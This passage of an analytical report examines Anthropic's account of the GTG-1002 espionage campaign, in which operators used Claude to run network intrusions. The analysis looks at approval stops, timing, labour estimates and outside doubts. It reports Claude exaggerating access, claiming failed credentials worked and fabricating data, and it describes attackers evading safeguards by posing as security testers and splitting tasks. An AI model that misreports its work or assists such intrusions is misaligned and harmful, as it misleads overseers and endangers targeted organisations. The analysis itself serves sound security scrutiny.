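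The rule for stolen credentials is also unclear. Anthropic wrote in one passage that people authorised the use of credentials for lateral movement, and in another that they reviewed the credentials and authorised access only to "particularly sensitive systems". Under the first description, Claude would have had to wait for approval before moving to any other system, whereas under the second it could have spread through ordinary systems without waiting and stopped only at the most sensitive ones.

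Approval sometimes came after the harm it was supposed to control. In the database example, Claude downloads the results before the operator approves the final selection. Anthropic wrote that the download went to a "local system", which could be a machine in the victim's network or one of the attackers' own. If it was the attackers' machine, they already had the data, and a slow approval would have delayed only their use of it.

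It is unclear why the stops existed. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the models "still requested approval to progress", which could mean that Claude asked of its own accord or that the operators had designed the framework that way. If the operators built in the stops, they could also remove them. But they had a good reason to keep them, because Claude sometimes falsely reported success.

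### Adding up the hours

The time a stage takes has three parts:

elapsed time = machine time + review time + waiting for a reviewer

Machine time is how long Claude and its tools spend working. Review time is how long a person spends reading the results and deciding. Waiting time runs from when Claude finishes to when someone starts reading. Anthropic's two examples give ranges for machine time and review time but no figure for waiting time.

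If the steps ran one after another and an operator was always ready, the figures come out as follows.

| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Total | Operator's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | about 1 to 4.2 hours | about 1 to 14% |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | about 2.1 to 6.3 hours | about 1 to 14% |
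| Both | 3 to 10 hours | 7 to 30 minutes | about 3.1 to 10.5 hours | about 1 to 14% |

The shares of 1 and 14 percent are extremes. The 1 percent figure combines the shortest review with the longest run by Claude, and the 14 percent figure does the reverse. If short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long runs, the operator's share would be 3 to 5 percent.

Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that operators had to spend more time carefully validating every result Claude reported, and that this limited how effective the operation was. It is hard to see how they could check several hours of work, which might include invented results, in 2 to 10 minutes. Anthropic may have timed only the decision itself, or the operators may have checked less carefully than Graham thought. If a proper check took an hour, the operator's share of the time in the first example would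 rise to between 20 and 50 percent.

The two examples also leave out a stage between them. The first ends with Claude exploring the systems it has just entered, and the second begins with stolen credentials that already work. In between, Claude had to collect credentials, test them on other systems and find its way to the database. Anthropic described this stage in some detail but gave no time for it, so the total of roughly 3 to 10.5 hours doesn't cover a complete intrusion, even one without any waiting.

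The gap also makes it impossible to calculate GTG-1002's breakout time from the published figures. Defenders often use this measure, which is the time from an intruder's first access to the first lateral movement. Claude gained access at some point during the first example and began lateral movement at some point in the untimed stage.

### Nine to six

GTG-1002's operators did not work around the clock, so they were not always ready. Klein told CyberScoop that usage logs showed the group working mostly "9am to 6pm like a standard bureaucrat". It took weekends off and seemed to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. Graham gave the House Committee on Homeland Security a similar account, and according to *Chatbots Are Becoming Really, Really Good Criminals*, the operators went to lunch "like clockwork".

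Anthropic offered these habits as evidence of who the hackers were, but they also affect how fast the hackers could work. Suppose Claude finishes a stage at 18:30, half an hour after the operators have left, and someone reads the result at 9:00 the next morning. The result has gone unread for 14.5 hours, longer than both timed examples combined, even at the top of their ranges. If this happens on a Friday, the result goes unread until Monday morning, 62.5 hours later.

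Nobody has published how often this happened. Operators could have responded within minutes to a result that arrived at 10:00, and if they knew how long a job usually took, they could have started it early enough to finish by six. But with four to six decisions per target, at least one overnight delay seems likely. Anthropic's report also mentions work that continued over several days, which is longer than the timed stages would take without waiting.

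It is not clear whether Claude kept working at night. The logs Klein described would normally include Claude's activity as well as the operators' instructions. If both followed office hours, Claude was idle for most of the night, and the group used it for about 45 of the 168 hours in a week. If Klein meant only the instructions, Claude may have finished long jobs after the operators stopped work for the day.

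Another witness at the hearing, the security investor Michael Coates, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that AI agents would free attackers from "time of day, hours awake, or the need for food or sleep". This is a reasonable prediction about the software, but the people supervising GTG-1002's software still took lunch breaks.

How much a delay helps a defender depends on when it occurs. If the operation pauses before exploitation, the victim has an extra night to fix the weakness or notice the scans while the attackers are still outside. If it pauses before lateral movement, the attackers already have access, and the victim has a night to find them before they spread. But an idle intruder leaves few new traces, so the extra time may be less useful than it sounds.

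Keeping office hours may even have helped the attackers against some targets. In September, 9:00 to 18:00 in China is 21:00 to 6:00 in New York, so an American company's security staff would mostly have been at home while the operators were approving attacks. Anthropic has not published where the targets were, so it is unclear how many this would have affected.

### Why a faster model might not help much

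Suppose an operator starts a four-hour job at 17:30 and goes home at 18:00. Claude finishes at 21:30, and the operator reads the result at 9:00 the next morning. A model twice as fast would finish two hours earlier, at 19:30, but the operator would still read the result at 9:00, so the total elapsed time would be the same.

The same applies to a longer campaign. Suppose the two timed stages take 10.5 hours of active work and three results each wait 14.5 hours overnight, for a total of 54 hours. A model twice as fast would save five hours of machine time, reducing the total by about 9 percent, if the same three results still arrived after working hours.

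That condition matters because a speed-up can sometimes save a whole night. A model ten times as fast would finish the four-hour job in 24 minutes, at 17:54, while the operator was still at work. Even a small speed-up could save the night if it moved a result from 18:10 to 17:50. A faster model would therefore bring no benefit much of the time, but a large one when it delivered a result before the operator left.

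The group could have saved time without improving the AI by putting someone on a night shift. In the first example of an overnight wait, a reviewer who answered at 18:40 would shorten the delay by more than fourteen hours. GTG-1002 apparently did not do this, which suggests that finishing each intrusion as quickly as possible was not its main concern. Spies often want lasting access, so a day's delay may have mattered little to the group.

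An operation could keep office hours and still be much faster with Claude than with people working by hand, because a human team also stops at night. For example, a job that takes people 24 working hours (an assumed figure) fills three eight-hour days, with two nights in between. If Claude does the same job in three hours, the group can finish it in one morning and avoid both nights.

### Why more targets would still help

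The operator can also make up for the overnight delay by having Claude work on more targets at once. With thirty targets instead of one, the operator would find thirty results in the morning, though each would be delayed just as long.

The operator then needs time to read them. At 2 to 10 minutes each, thirty reviews like the one in the first example would take 1 to 5 hours. In the slower case, the last target on the list would wait until the afternoon, so its intrusion would take somewhat longer.

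At two to ten minutes per review, one person could complete between 48 and 240 reviews in an eight-hour day. Up to that limit, output would grow almost in proportion to the number of targets. Beyond it, results would arrive faster than one person could read them, and the group would need another operator or shorter reviews.

GTG-1002 was probably well below that limit. If all thirty targets had reached the first timed review and four had reached the second, the operators would have spent between 80 minutes and 6 hours 20 minutes on those reviews over the entire campaign. Other decisions and any careful checking would have taken more time. Still, by Anthropic's figures, the group had enough time for reviews. The delays came mainly from hours when nobody was there to do them.

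### Fewer approvals in later operations

Later groups seem to have left fewer decisions to people. Anthropic wrote that in the cyber operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, humans "remained in the loop by setting the targets of attacks and reviewing exfiltration". It did not mention human approval before exploitation or before the use of stolen credentials. This was a general summary, so some groups may still have required those approvals. A group that didn't could let an intrusion run overnight, from the first scan to the theft of data.

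One of the later groups, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Russian state espionage, automated the work of keeping its malware undetected. Its agents checked whether security products had started to recognise the malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. According to Anthropic, the human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions behind these workflows. A security company that blocked the malware in the evening could no longer count on the attackers waiting until morning to rebuild it.

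## How much work Claude did, and how much was usable

GTG-1002's operators made only a few decisions per target and left the rest to Claude. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that one operator could do what would otherwise take a team of ten. Both estimates depend on what counts as work, and Anthropic did not explain how either figure allows for the false results Claude produced.

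### 80 to 90 percent of what

Anthropic and its staff described the AI's share of the work in at least five ways. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work" and that humans accounted for 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In its blog post, Anthropic described the AI's share as 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". Before the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham described it as a share of "campaign tasks" in his written statement and of "the work that previously required humans to do" in his spoken one.

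The word "tactical" probably matters most, because it normally covers the hands-on steps of an intrusion, such as running a scan or trying a password, but not choosing targets, planning or building the attack framework. If the hands-on steps were half of all the work in the campaign, 80 to 90 percent of them would be only 40 to 45 percent of the total. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* pointed out the difference between "tactical operations" and "the campaign", and said it was unclear whether Anthropic meant the same thing by both.

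Anthropic estimated that humans did 10 to 20 percent of the work by effort, but in its two timed examples the operator's share of the time was probably 3 to 5 percent and at most about 14 percent. Either the operators did work that the examples leave out, or Anthropic did not measure effort in time.

Anthropic based the figure on the pace of activity, request volumes and activity patterns. These show how busy Claude was, but not how long a person would have needed to do the same work. Anthropic has not published a list of the tasks or a rule for counting them.

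### Requests, tasks and hours

The same events can produce very different percentages for Claude's share of the work. In an invented example, Claude makes 3,000 requests during one intrusion and the operator types six instructions. Claude does 34 of the 40 tasks. Claude works for six hours and the operator works for two. A skilled person would have needed 38 hours to do Claude's part by hand, and people spent ten hours per target building the framework.

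| What is counted | Claude | People | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and instructions | 3,000 | 6 | 99.8% |
| Tasks | 34 | 6 | 85% |
| Hours actually spent | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Hours of human work done or replaced | 38 | 2 | 95% |
| Hours of human work, with the framework included | 38 | 12 | 76% |

People would seem to have done almost none of the work if it were measured by requests, and a quarter of it if it were measured by time. Claude's share falls between 80 and 90 percent only when measured by tasks, and that figure depends on where one task ends and the next begins. If an investigator counted one of Claude's large scans as ten smaller tasks, Claude's share would rise from 85 to 88 percent, even though the work was the same.

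Hours of human work are the right unit for judging how many people the AI replaced. Graham's spoken wording comes closest to that unit, but the evidence Anthropic cited is closer to a count of requests.

### One operator and a team of ten

Graham gave the House Committee on Homeland Security a preliminary estimate that the group had used Claude to do "the work of a 10-person team managed by one human operator". Klein had told CyberScoop in November that the work would have taken about ten people. Anthropic wrote of "entire teams of experienced hackers" in its November documents but gave no number.

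The estimate and the percentage may well be two versions of one judgement, since Graham offered the 80 to 90 percent as an example of what he meant. A short calculation connects them. Suppose a campaign would take people 100 hours without AI. If Claude does 90 hours' worth, people do the other 10, and each hour of their time now covers ten hours of work. In general:

labour multiplier = 1 / (1 − AI share of the work)

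The multiplier is 5 if the AI did 80 percent of the work and 10 if it did 90 percent, so a ten-person team fits only the top of Anthropic's range. If Graham meant ten workers plus a manager, the AI's share would have to be ten elevenths, or about 91 percent.

When the percentage is high, a small change in it makes a large difference to the multiplier, which is 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. The choice of unit therefore affects the multiplier even more than it affects the percentage. For the invented intrusion, the formula gives a multiplier of 4 from the hours actually spent, about 7 from the tasks, 20 from the hours of human work and 501 from the requests.

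Graham's estimate leaves out how many operators GTG-1002 had and how long the ten people would have needed. Anthropic's full report refers to operators handing work to one another, so there must have been at least two. If three people ran the campaign full-time and ten would have needed just as long without AI, each of the three did the work of about 3.3 people.

At the hearing, Representative Morgan Luttrell went much further, suggesting that AI had reduced "hundreds of attackers down to 2 or 3". That would be a multiplier of at least 67, and nothing in Graham's testimony supports it.

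### What the multiplier takes for granted

The formula assumes that people would have had to do everything Claude did. Some of that work may have been unnecessary, or easy to automate without AI. Easterly, the former US cybersecurity official, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that it was still unknown which tasks AI had accelerated and "what could have been done with standard tooling". Suppose an ordinary script could have handled half of Claude's 90 hours. A team without AI would then have needed 55 hours instead of 100, and the multiplier would fall from 10 to 5.5.

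The formula also leaves out the time spent building the framework, even though Klein called that the hardest part. If building it took ten hours per target and each target took another ten hours of an operator's time, people would spend 20 hours to get 100 hours' worth of work, for a multiplier of 5. The building time per target falls as the group reuses the software.

Finally, the formula counts all of Claude's output as usable. If only 60 percent of Claude's 90 hours' worth of work was usable, Claude would contribute 54 useful hours and the operator 10, and the multiplier would be 6.4.

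With all three adjustments, the saving in labour drops to about 1.9-fold. The inputs are made up, so this isn't an estimate for GTG-1002, but it shows how easily a tenfold saving could turn out to be twofold. Checking Claude's results probably doesn't reduce the saving further, since Graham included it in the 10 to 20 percent of the work that people did.

### Ten times the labour is not ten times the speed

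A labour multiplier of 10 means the group needs a tenth as many hours of human work. How soon the intrusion finishes also depends on how long Claude takes to do its part.

Take the 100 hours of work again, and suppose that one person would do it alone, step by step. With Claude handling 90 hours' worth, the operator still has 10 hours to do:

elapsed time = 10 hours + 90 hours ÷ Claude's speed relative to a person

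If Claude works at the same speed as a person, the job still takes 100 hours, though the operator is free for most of them. If Claude is three times as fast, the job takes 40 hours, and if it is nine times as fast, 20 hours. The job would take 10 hours, a tenfold speedup, only if Claude took no time at all. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when one part of it is sped up.

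The speed advantage over a team is smaller still. Ten people who divided the 100 hours of work perfectly would finish in 10 hours, the same time as one operator with an infinitely fast Claude. Real teams never divide work that neatly, so the operator could still finish sooner, but doing the work of ten people mainly reduces the number of staff needed.

According to PC Gamer, Bob Rudis, who heads security research at GreyNoise Intelligence, told reporters that the technique "speeds things up" for a tiny fraction of attackers and "likely lowers labor costs", but that it did not meaningfully change the threat.

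The saving may be modest for a government with plenty of trained hackers, but it could matter more to a group that has one capable person and cannot hire nine others.

### Passwords that failed and secrets that were public

Some of what Claude delivered was wrong. Anthropic reported that Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Graham said it sometimes reported success when it had failed. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude "would exaggerate its access and capabilities", for instance by saying it had entered an internal system when it had not. He described operators telling Claude, in effect, that something didn't look right and asking whether it was sure.

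Accounts differ on how often Claude exaggerated or invented results. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". The blog post, which far more people will have read, used only the word "occasionally". Graham told Congress that the models "frequently hallucinated", which applies the stronger adverb to both exaggeration and invention. Anthropic has not published an error rate, so readers cannot tell which wording is fairest.

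Some errors were also harder to catch than others. A false password was easy to catch, because the framework could try to log in with it. The group could also confirm automatically whether an attack on a weakness had worked. Discovering that a supposedly secret document was already on the company's website took more effort, and someone had to know enough about the company to be suspicious.

Claude may also have missed weaknesses. If it wrongly reported that a server had none, the operators had little reason to look again, and the mistake would not show up as a false claim. Anthropic did not discuss errors of this kind, which would have reduced the number of break-ins rather than slowed the group down.

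### What checking costs

Suppose an operator needs five minutes to check each finding, and 60 percent of the findings are true. A hundred findings take 500 minutes to check and yield 60 true ones, so each true finding costs 8.3 minutes of a person's time. The calculation is simply:

cost of a true finding = time per check ÷ share of findings that are true

At 90 percent true, the cost is 5.6 minutes. At 30 percent it is 16.7 minutes, and at 10 percent it is 50.

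The five minutes and the 60 percent are invented, and assuming that every finding takes the same time to check makes the AI's output look more useful. A real result can be quick to confirm because it works. A person rejecting a false one may have to rule out other explanations for the failure, such as a typing error or a server that is temporarily down. If true findings took five minutes to check and false ones took twenty, people would spend an average of 18.3 minutes per true finding, including the time spent rejecting false ones.

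Checking also limits how much a faster model can help. An operator who spends eight hours on five-minute checks gets through 96 findings, about 58 of them true. If Claude produces findings twice as fast, the operator still ends the day with about 58 true ones, and more findings left to check. A more accurate model would raise the number of true findings without any extra checking.

The 2 to 10 minutes that GTG-1002's operators reportedly spent on a review before an attack would allow two such checks at most.

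### About four break-ins from thirty targets

Most of the attempted intrusions failed. Claude's work on the failed attempts counts towards the 80 to 90 percent figure, and presumably towards the ten-person estimate, but it gained the group little or nothing.

Nobody has published the success rate of a comparable human team against the same targets, so the results don't show whether Claude was a poor hacker. Four break-ins out of thirty targets would be half as many as a team of ten people got if they would have broken into eight in the same time, but twice as many if they would have broken into two. State-sponsored groups also fail often, and they don't publish their failures.

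Some attempts may count as unsuccessful only because they were still in reconnaissance when Anthropic banned the accounts. The company has not said how many attempts its bans interrupted.

A low success rate is less of a problem for an operator who spends an hour or two on each target than for a team that spends a month on each and has to choose carefully. Failures would still put the group at risk, because every attempt gives a victim, or Anthropic, another chance to notice.

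### Tentler's objection

Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that the hackers could have got such good results from Claude. He asked on the social network Mastodon why "the models give these attackers what they want 90% of the time" when everyone else has to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. PC Gamer reprinted the remark and reported that he also wanted to see logs.

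Anthropic's 90 percent figure is the share of the work that AI did, not the share that succeeded. By Anthropic's own account, the attackers' results included passwords that failed, public documents labelled as secrets and about four break-ins.

Tentler's point about refusals is stronger, because legitimate testers do run into them. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a programme that lets approved security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards, which implies that those safeguards sometimes get in their way. GTG-1002 avoided refusals by lying about who it was and splitting the attack into harmless-looking pieces, so an honest tester who describes the whole job in one message may well get a worse response than GTG-1002 did.

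Another possible explanation is that the group's framework made Claude more useful than it is in an ordinary chat window. This is plausible, but a special framework is not always necessary, at least for practice break-ins. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators*, ran 13 open-source frameworks for automated security testing on a common set of these exercises, along with two general coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, that had only minimal instructions. The coding agents scored 72 and 69, better than most of the specialised frameworks. The result also weakens Tentler's premise, because it means that people outside the group could get useful work from an ordinary agent with little preparation.

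Coates, the security investor, told the House Committee on Homeland Security about a Stanford test in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network, and 82 percent of the vulnerabilities it reported were valid.

Selection probably explains part of the gap between Tentler's experience and Anthropic's account. Many people try to misuse Claude, and Anthropic writes reports about the most successful or unusual of them. Tentler was comparing an ordinary user's results with the best result from many attackers.

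According to Anthropic, later attackers who adopted the same method ranged from state services to lone individuals. The operators of one espionage campaign included two undergraduates. In one large theft of login tokens, AI agents did "nearly all of the work". These cases make it harder to argue that GTG-1002 was a one-off or exaggerated, but the accounts of them come from Anthropic, whose word Tentler was unwilling to take.

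### Whether newer models make fewer false claims

Evidence from 2026 suggests that models have become more accurate in some security work but still produce exaggerated claims. None of it was gathered under the conditions of GTG-1002's campaign, so there is no direct before-and-after comparison.

Each practice break-in that Peng and colleagues used contains a "flag", a hidden piece of text that proves the tester got in. Eight of the 13 frameworks reported a false flag at least once, sometimes because the model mistook similar-looking text for the flag. False flags still occurred when the researchers replaced the underlying model with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, two leading models of early 2026. A false flag can waste a reviewer's time, and it may also cause the framework to stop looking for the real one. More than 15 researchers spent four months checking about 1,500 logs.

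Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports more favourable results. Anthropic and about fifty partners used Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, to look for weaknesses in important software. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical severity. They confirmed that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent deserved a high or critical rating. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

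If each check took five minutes, those percentages mean reviewers would spend 5.5 minutes for each real weakness they confirmed and 8 minutes for each serious one. Actual checks take much longer. Anthropic wrote that reviewers had to reproduce each problem, reassess its severity and look for existing fixes, and that human capacity for this work had become the bottleneck.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questioned the 90 percent figure about five months into the project. Patrick Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, counted 202 fixed findings, 245 withdrawn and 2 duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger, so fewer than half of the closed cases ended in a fix. But more than 2,000 others were still waiting for an outcome, and withdrawing a report is usually quicker than repairing software, so the final results will probably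 look better. His comparison of severity ratings is stronger evidence. Among the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers.

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026), the lead developer of the free data-transfer program curl, writes that the model's first report on his code listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw*, his team spent hours on the list and found one real vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms, and one was an ordinary bug. Five findings are too few to compare with 1,752, and curl's developers had already searched their code unusually thoroughly. Stenberg also wrote that researchers using AI were sending him many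 high-quality reports.

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that Claude frequently overstated findings and occasionally invented data. The Glasswing figures look similar, since most of the weaknesses were real but many were rated too high. Finding flaws in source code differs from breaking into a live network, though, so the model may make different mistakes in each.

Attackers can automate some of the checking, so they may not have to wait for more truthful models. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal in 2026 whose software re-tested whether each finding gave working access and added only those that passed to a report. Another attacker had agents vet findings from several AI models.

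Having one AI judge another's findings is less reliable than testing them. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026), a study of AI-assisted bug hunting, warns that the report under review can bias an AI judge. In its method, a coding agent tries to trigger the suspected flaw in an isolated environment, and the finding is left unresolved if that is impossible.

Tests can also go wrong if the target supplies false evidence, as some defenders do with decoy systems. *ATOBench* (2026) tested AI testing agents against such deception in 450 runs and found that an agent could stay busy without properly verifying anything. Automatic tests also do little to show whether a stolen document is valuable, so GTG-1002's operators had to judge that themselves or trust Claude's rating.

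## What outsiders could check, and their doubts

Readers could check little of Anthropic's report because the company published no logs and named no victims. Security researchers began to object within a day. They criticized the lack of technical evidence, which leaves room to doubt that the intrusions happened as described. They also said the methods were old, which bears on how much the AI added, and questioned Anthropic's motives, which affects how far to trust its estimates. Their doubts about why Chinese spies would use an American product mostly concern who the attackers were.

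### No indicators, logs or names

Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, wrote on LinkedIn the day after publication that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". According to CyberScoop, he complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that let others look for the same intruder.

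Murray (2025), a researcher at the University of Melbourne, explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that these traces help companies infer whether the same group attacked them. If one company publishes the address of a computer that attacked it, another can search its own records for that address. Anthropic published no such indicators, so defenders could not tell whether they were among the thirty targets. Murray pointed out that the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign counterparts had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign.

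An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn said Anthropic's report "smells like bullshit". The Stack, a technology news site, reprinted djnn's list of what such a report normally contains, including domain names, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and a table of their techniques in MITRE's standard terms. The list of unanswered questions included what the hackers had taken, who was at risk, and how an emergency response team could recognise an AI agent in its network.

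Other publications later filled a few of these gaps. MITRE catalogued the techniques, and Guru and colleagues named the operating system on which the group ran Claude Code. The network addresses and the victims' names are still not public.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. He told CyberScoop, "Within private circles, we are sharing", and said the company had not wanted to give the indicators to the general public. Graham later told the House Committee on Homeland Security under oath that the recipients included other leading AI developers.

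This answers the charge that Anthropic kept everything to itself, but it didn't help companies outside those agreements. Klein gave no reason for the secrecy. Investigators sometimes hold indicators back to avoid warning the attackers, but GTG-1002 presumably knew it had been detected once Anthropic banned its accounts. Anthropic later changed its practice. Its September 2026 report on other campaigns included indicators, and security experts largely applauded it, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026).

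Indicators might have been less useful than usual here. The group mostly used free tools, and the fingerprint of a popular network scanner would match every legitimate tester who runs it. The group also hid its connections behind its own network, so the addresses Anthropic saw may not have been the ones the targets saw.

### What an indicator can prove

If a chemical company had found one of GTG-1002's addresses in its September 2025 records, next to an unfamiliar account on a database, that would have been good evidence of an intrusion, independent of Anthropic. Several such discoveries could have tested the count of thirty targets and a handful of break-ins.

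None of them would have shown how fast Claude worked. An address shows where a connection came from, but not whether a person, a fixed script or a language model chose the command sent through it. Beaumont and djnn were right that the evidence was missing, but the claims about speed would have been almost as hard to check even if Anthropic had published everything they asked for.

A victim company can learn more from its own records, because they normally include times. With enough entries, it could work out how long the intruder took to get from the first break-in to the data. But if commands stopped at 11:38 and resumed at 11:47, the victim couldn't tell from those times whether an operator was reading Claude's report, Claude was still writing it, or a password cracker was running on the attackers' own machine. Anthropic could rule out some of these explanations using its usage logs, which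 record when Claude was working and when the next instruction reached it.

Outsiders can sometimes infer that an attacker is using AI. In October 2025 the security company Volexity published indicators for a group it calls UTA0388 and stated with high confidence that the group used language models. The Stack quoted Volexity as citing the hackers' nonsensical decisions, their tempo and the great variety of their campaigns. Volexity treated tempo as one clue among several and warned that no single piece of data could be conclusive. That caution is a better guide than Anthropic's claim that tempo alone "proves" the use of an autonomous model, even though Anthropic had far better access to its attackers' AI use.

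### Old methods and what AI added to them

Beaumont also objected that the techniques in the report were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic agrees that the techniques were not new. The disagreement is about whether linking them through an AI agent was new, and whether it made much difference.

In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but said he was scared by how far the AI had directed their sequence. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, saw "advanced automation" under human direction and argued that "similar efficiencies could be achieved with existing frameworks and scripting".

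If Mitrokotsa is right, GTG-1002 may have been fast, but not because of the AI. Neither she nor Anthropic offered a measurement. Existing software gives some support to both sides. *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, a report on the doubts by the German technology site heise online, mentions Hexstrike, a package that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools. So the general idea was already available to anyone. But the report adds that such packages still need intensive human intervention and expertise. By Anthropic's own account, GTG-1002's operators spent minutes supervising hours of work. If that is accurate, their framework needed less intervention than those packages.

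Easterly, the former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks. She asked what AI had added to standard tools, where the model had invented results, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the output was. She also asked for prompts, code samples, failures and "friction points", the places where the work got stuck.

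Easterly's request bears most directly on speed. A prompt and its result would show whether Claude made a judgement that a script could not have made. A record of failures would show how much time Claude spent on attempts that failed. Anthropic has since answered parts of the request in general terms, with Graham's testimony about invented results and the points at which people approved the next step, but it has not published the samples. Full prompts could help other attackers, which is a fair reason to withhold them, but counts of failures and interventions would reveal little that attackers could use.

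Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, said in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* that there was "nothing new to defend against here", but that defenders had much less time to spot an attack. He was relying on Anthropic's description, so his comment explains why the speed would matter even if the techniques were old, but it isn't evidence that the attack was fast.

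### Marketing and regulatory capture

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source AI models out of existence. He was replying to Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator whom the report had alarmed, and told him that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, according to The Stack. Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example through rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Daniel Card, a security professional, called the report "a marketing stunt", heise online reported.

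Anthropic used the case to argue for policies. A month after the report, Graham asked the House Committee on Homeland Security to give the federal centre that tests AI models a permanent legal basis, set up formal channels for sharing intelligence about misuse, and keep advanced chips away from China. He also favoured "light-touch" rules requiring the largest developers to disclose how they manage national security risks. None of this would ban open-source models, but the chip controls would hold back Chinese developers, which are Anthropic's competitors as well as a security concern. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta had released open models and stood to lose from restrictions on them.

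The report also contains some advertising, because it could leave readers thinking that Claude is dangerous enough in attackers' hands that defenders need it too. Anthropic ended the report by recommending AI for defence, and mentioned that its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from this case.

On the other hand, much of the report is bad publicity for Anthropic. The company admitted that the hackers had got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms, that Claude had often exaggerated its results, and that most of the attempted break-ins had failed. It also raised the question of why it should keep releasing such models. If Anthropic had wanted to invent a frightening story about its product, it could have left out details such as the false passwords. Seun Ajao, a data science lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University,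 told Live Science that the made-up findings and the low success rate were among the details that "ring true", although he thought the AI's autonomy was probably overstated.

These admissions make it unlikely that Anthropic made up the campaign. They are weaker evidence that it described the speed accurately, because Anthropic doesn't admit anywhere in the report that Claude was slow. For instance, it gave no figure for how long finished work waited for an operator. A fast, independent Claude is embarrassing for the company's safety team, but it also makes the product look impressive and helps the company argue its case in Washington. If the report is biased, it most likely overstates the pace.

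A similar problem arose in 2024, when Anthropic's security chief at the time, Jason Clinton, wrote that its Opus model could find complex security flaws in source code with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, noticed that the model appeared to have hallucinated both the flaw and the fix. According to The Stack, Clinton explained that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. The inflated request rate of November 2025 also appeared in a post for general readers, while the full report had the lower rate. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to prefer Anthropic's technical documents to its summaries, and to give its exact figures more weight than phrases such as "simply impossible to match".

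### Why a Chinese group would choose Claude

Tiffany Saade, a researcher on Cisco's AI defence team, accepted that tools like Claude give attackers speed and scale, but the choice of model puzzled her. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could use a private model, and that she would have expected it to build something in-house, because Anthropic and OpenAI have large security teams that were likely to notice an attack. "So they did want to be seen", she concluded, and suggested that the operation might have been a message to Washington about what China's hackers could do. The Grugq, a pseudonymous security researcher, asked drily why China's hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI.

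Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group had probably chosen Claude over other models for its advanced coding and its ability to work as an agent, and that American restrictions on chip exports had kept Chinese models behind. This explanation is reasonable, although it also supported his argument for keeping the restrictions. In the same statement he said that many existing models could "soon" carry out such an attack, which implies that he thought Claude's advantage would not last long.

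Saade's theory also fits poorly with how the group behaved. It hid its connections, spread the work over many accounts and lied to Claude about what it was doing. A group that wanted headlines could have taken less trouble, and it could not have known that Anthropic would publish anything. The group may simply have accepted the risk of detection, because replacing a banned account costs much less than a stolen database is worth.

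Other state-linked groups besides GTG-1002 took that risk. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that hackers it believed to be linked to China were using its models. In September 2026, according to Martin, Anthropic described a Russia-linked group that had used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. In both cases an AI company was reporting on its own customers, so the accounts share some of the weaknesses of the November report. Still, they suggest that choosing an American model was fairly ordinary.

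Doubts about the choice of model mainly weaken the attribution to China. Claude's requests would have come just as quickly if the operators had been criminals or contractors. Saade's theory would matter for speed because a group staging a demonstration might have worked faster and more noisily than in a normal operation. The campaign would then be a poor guide to how spies normally use AI.

### What others have confirmed

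As of late 2026, nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published independent evidence of the campaign. No target seems to have publicly identified itself, and no company that received the indicators seems to have said what it found. Several official and expert documents describe the case, which can make it look better confirmed than it is.

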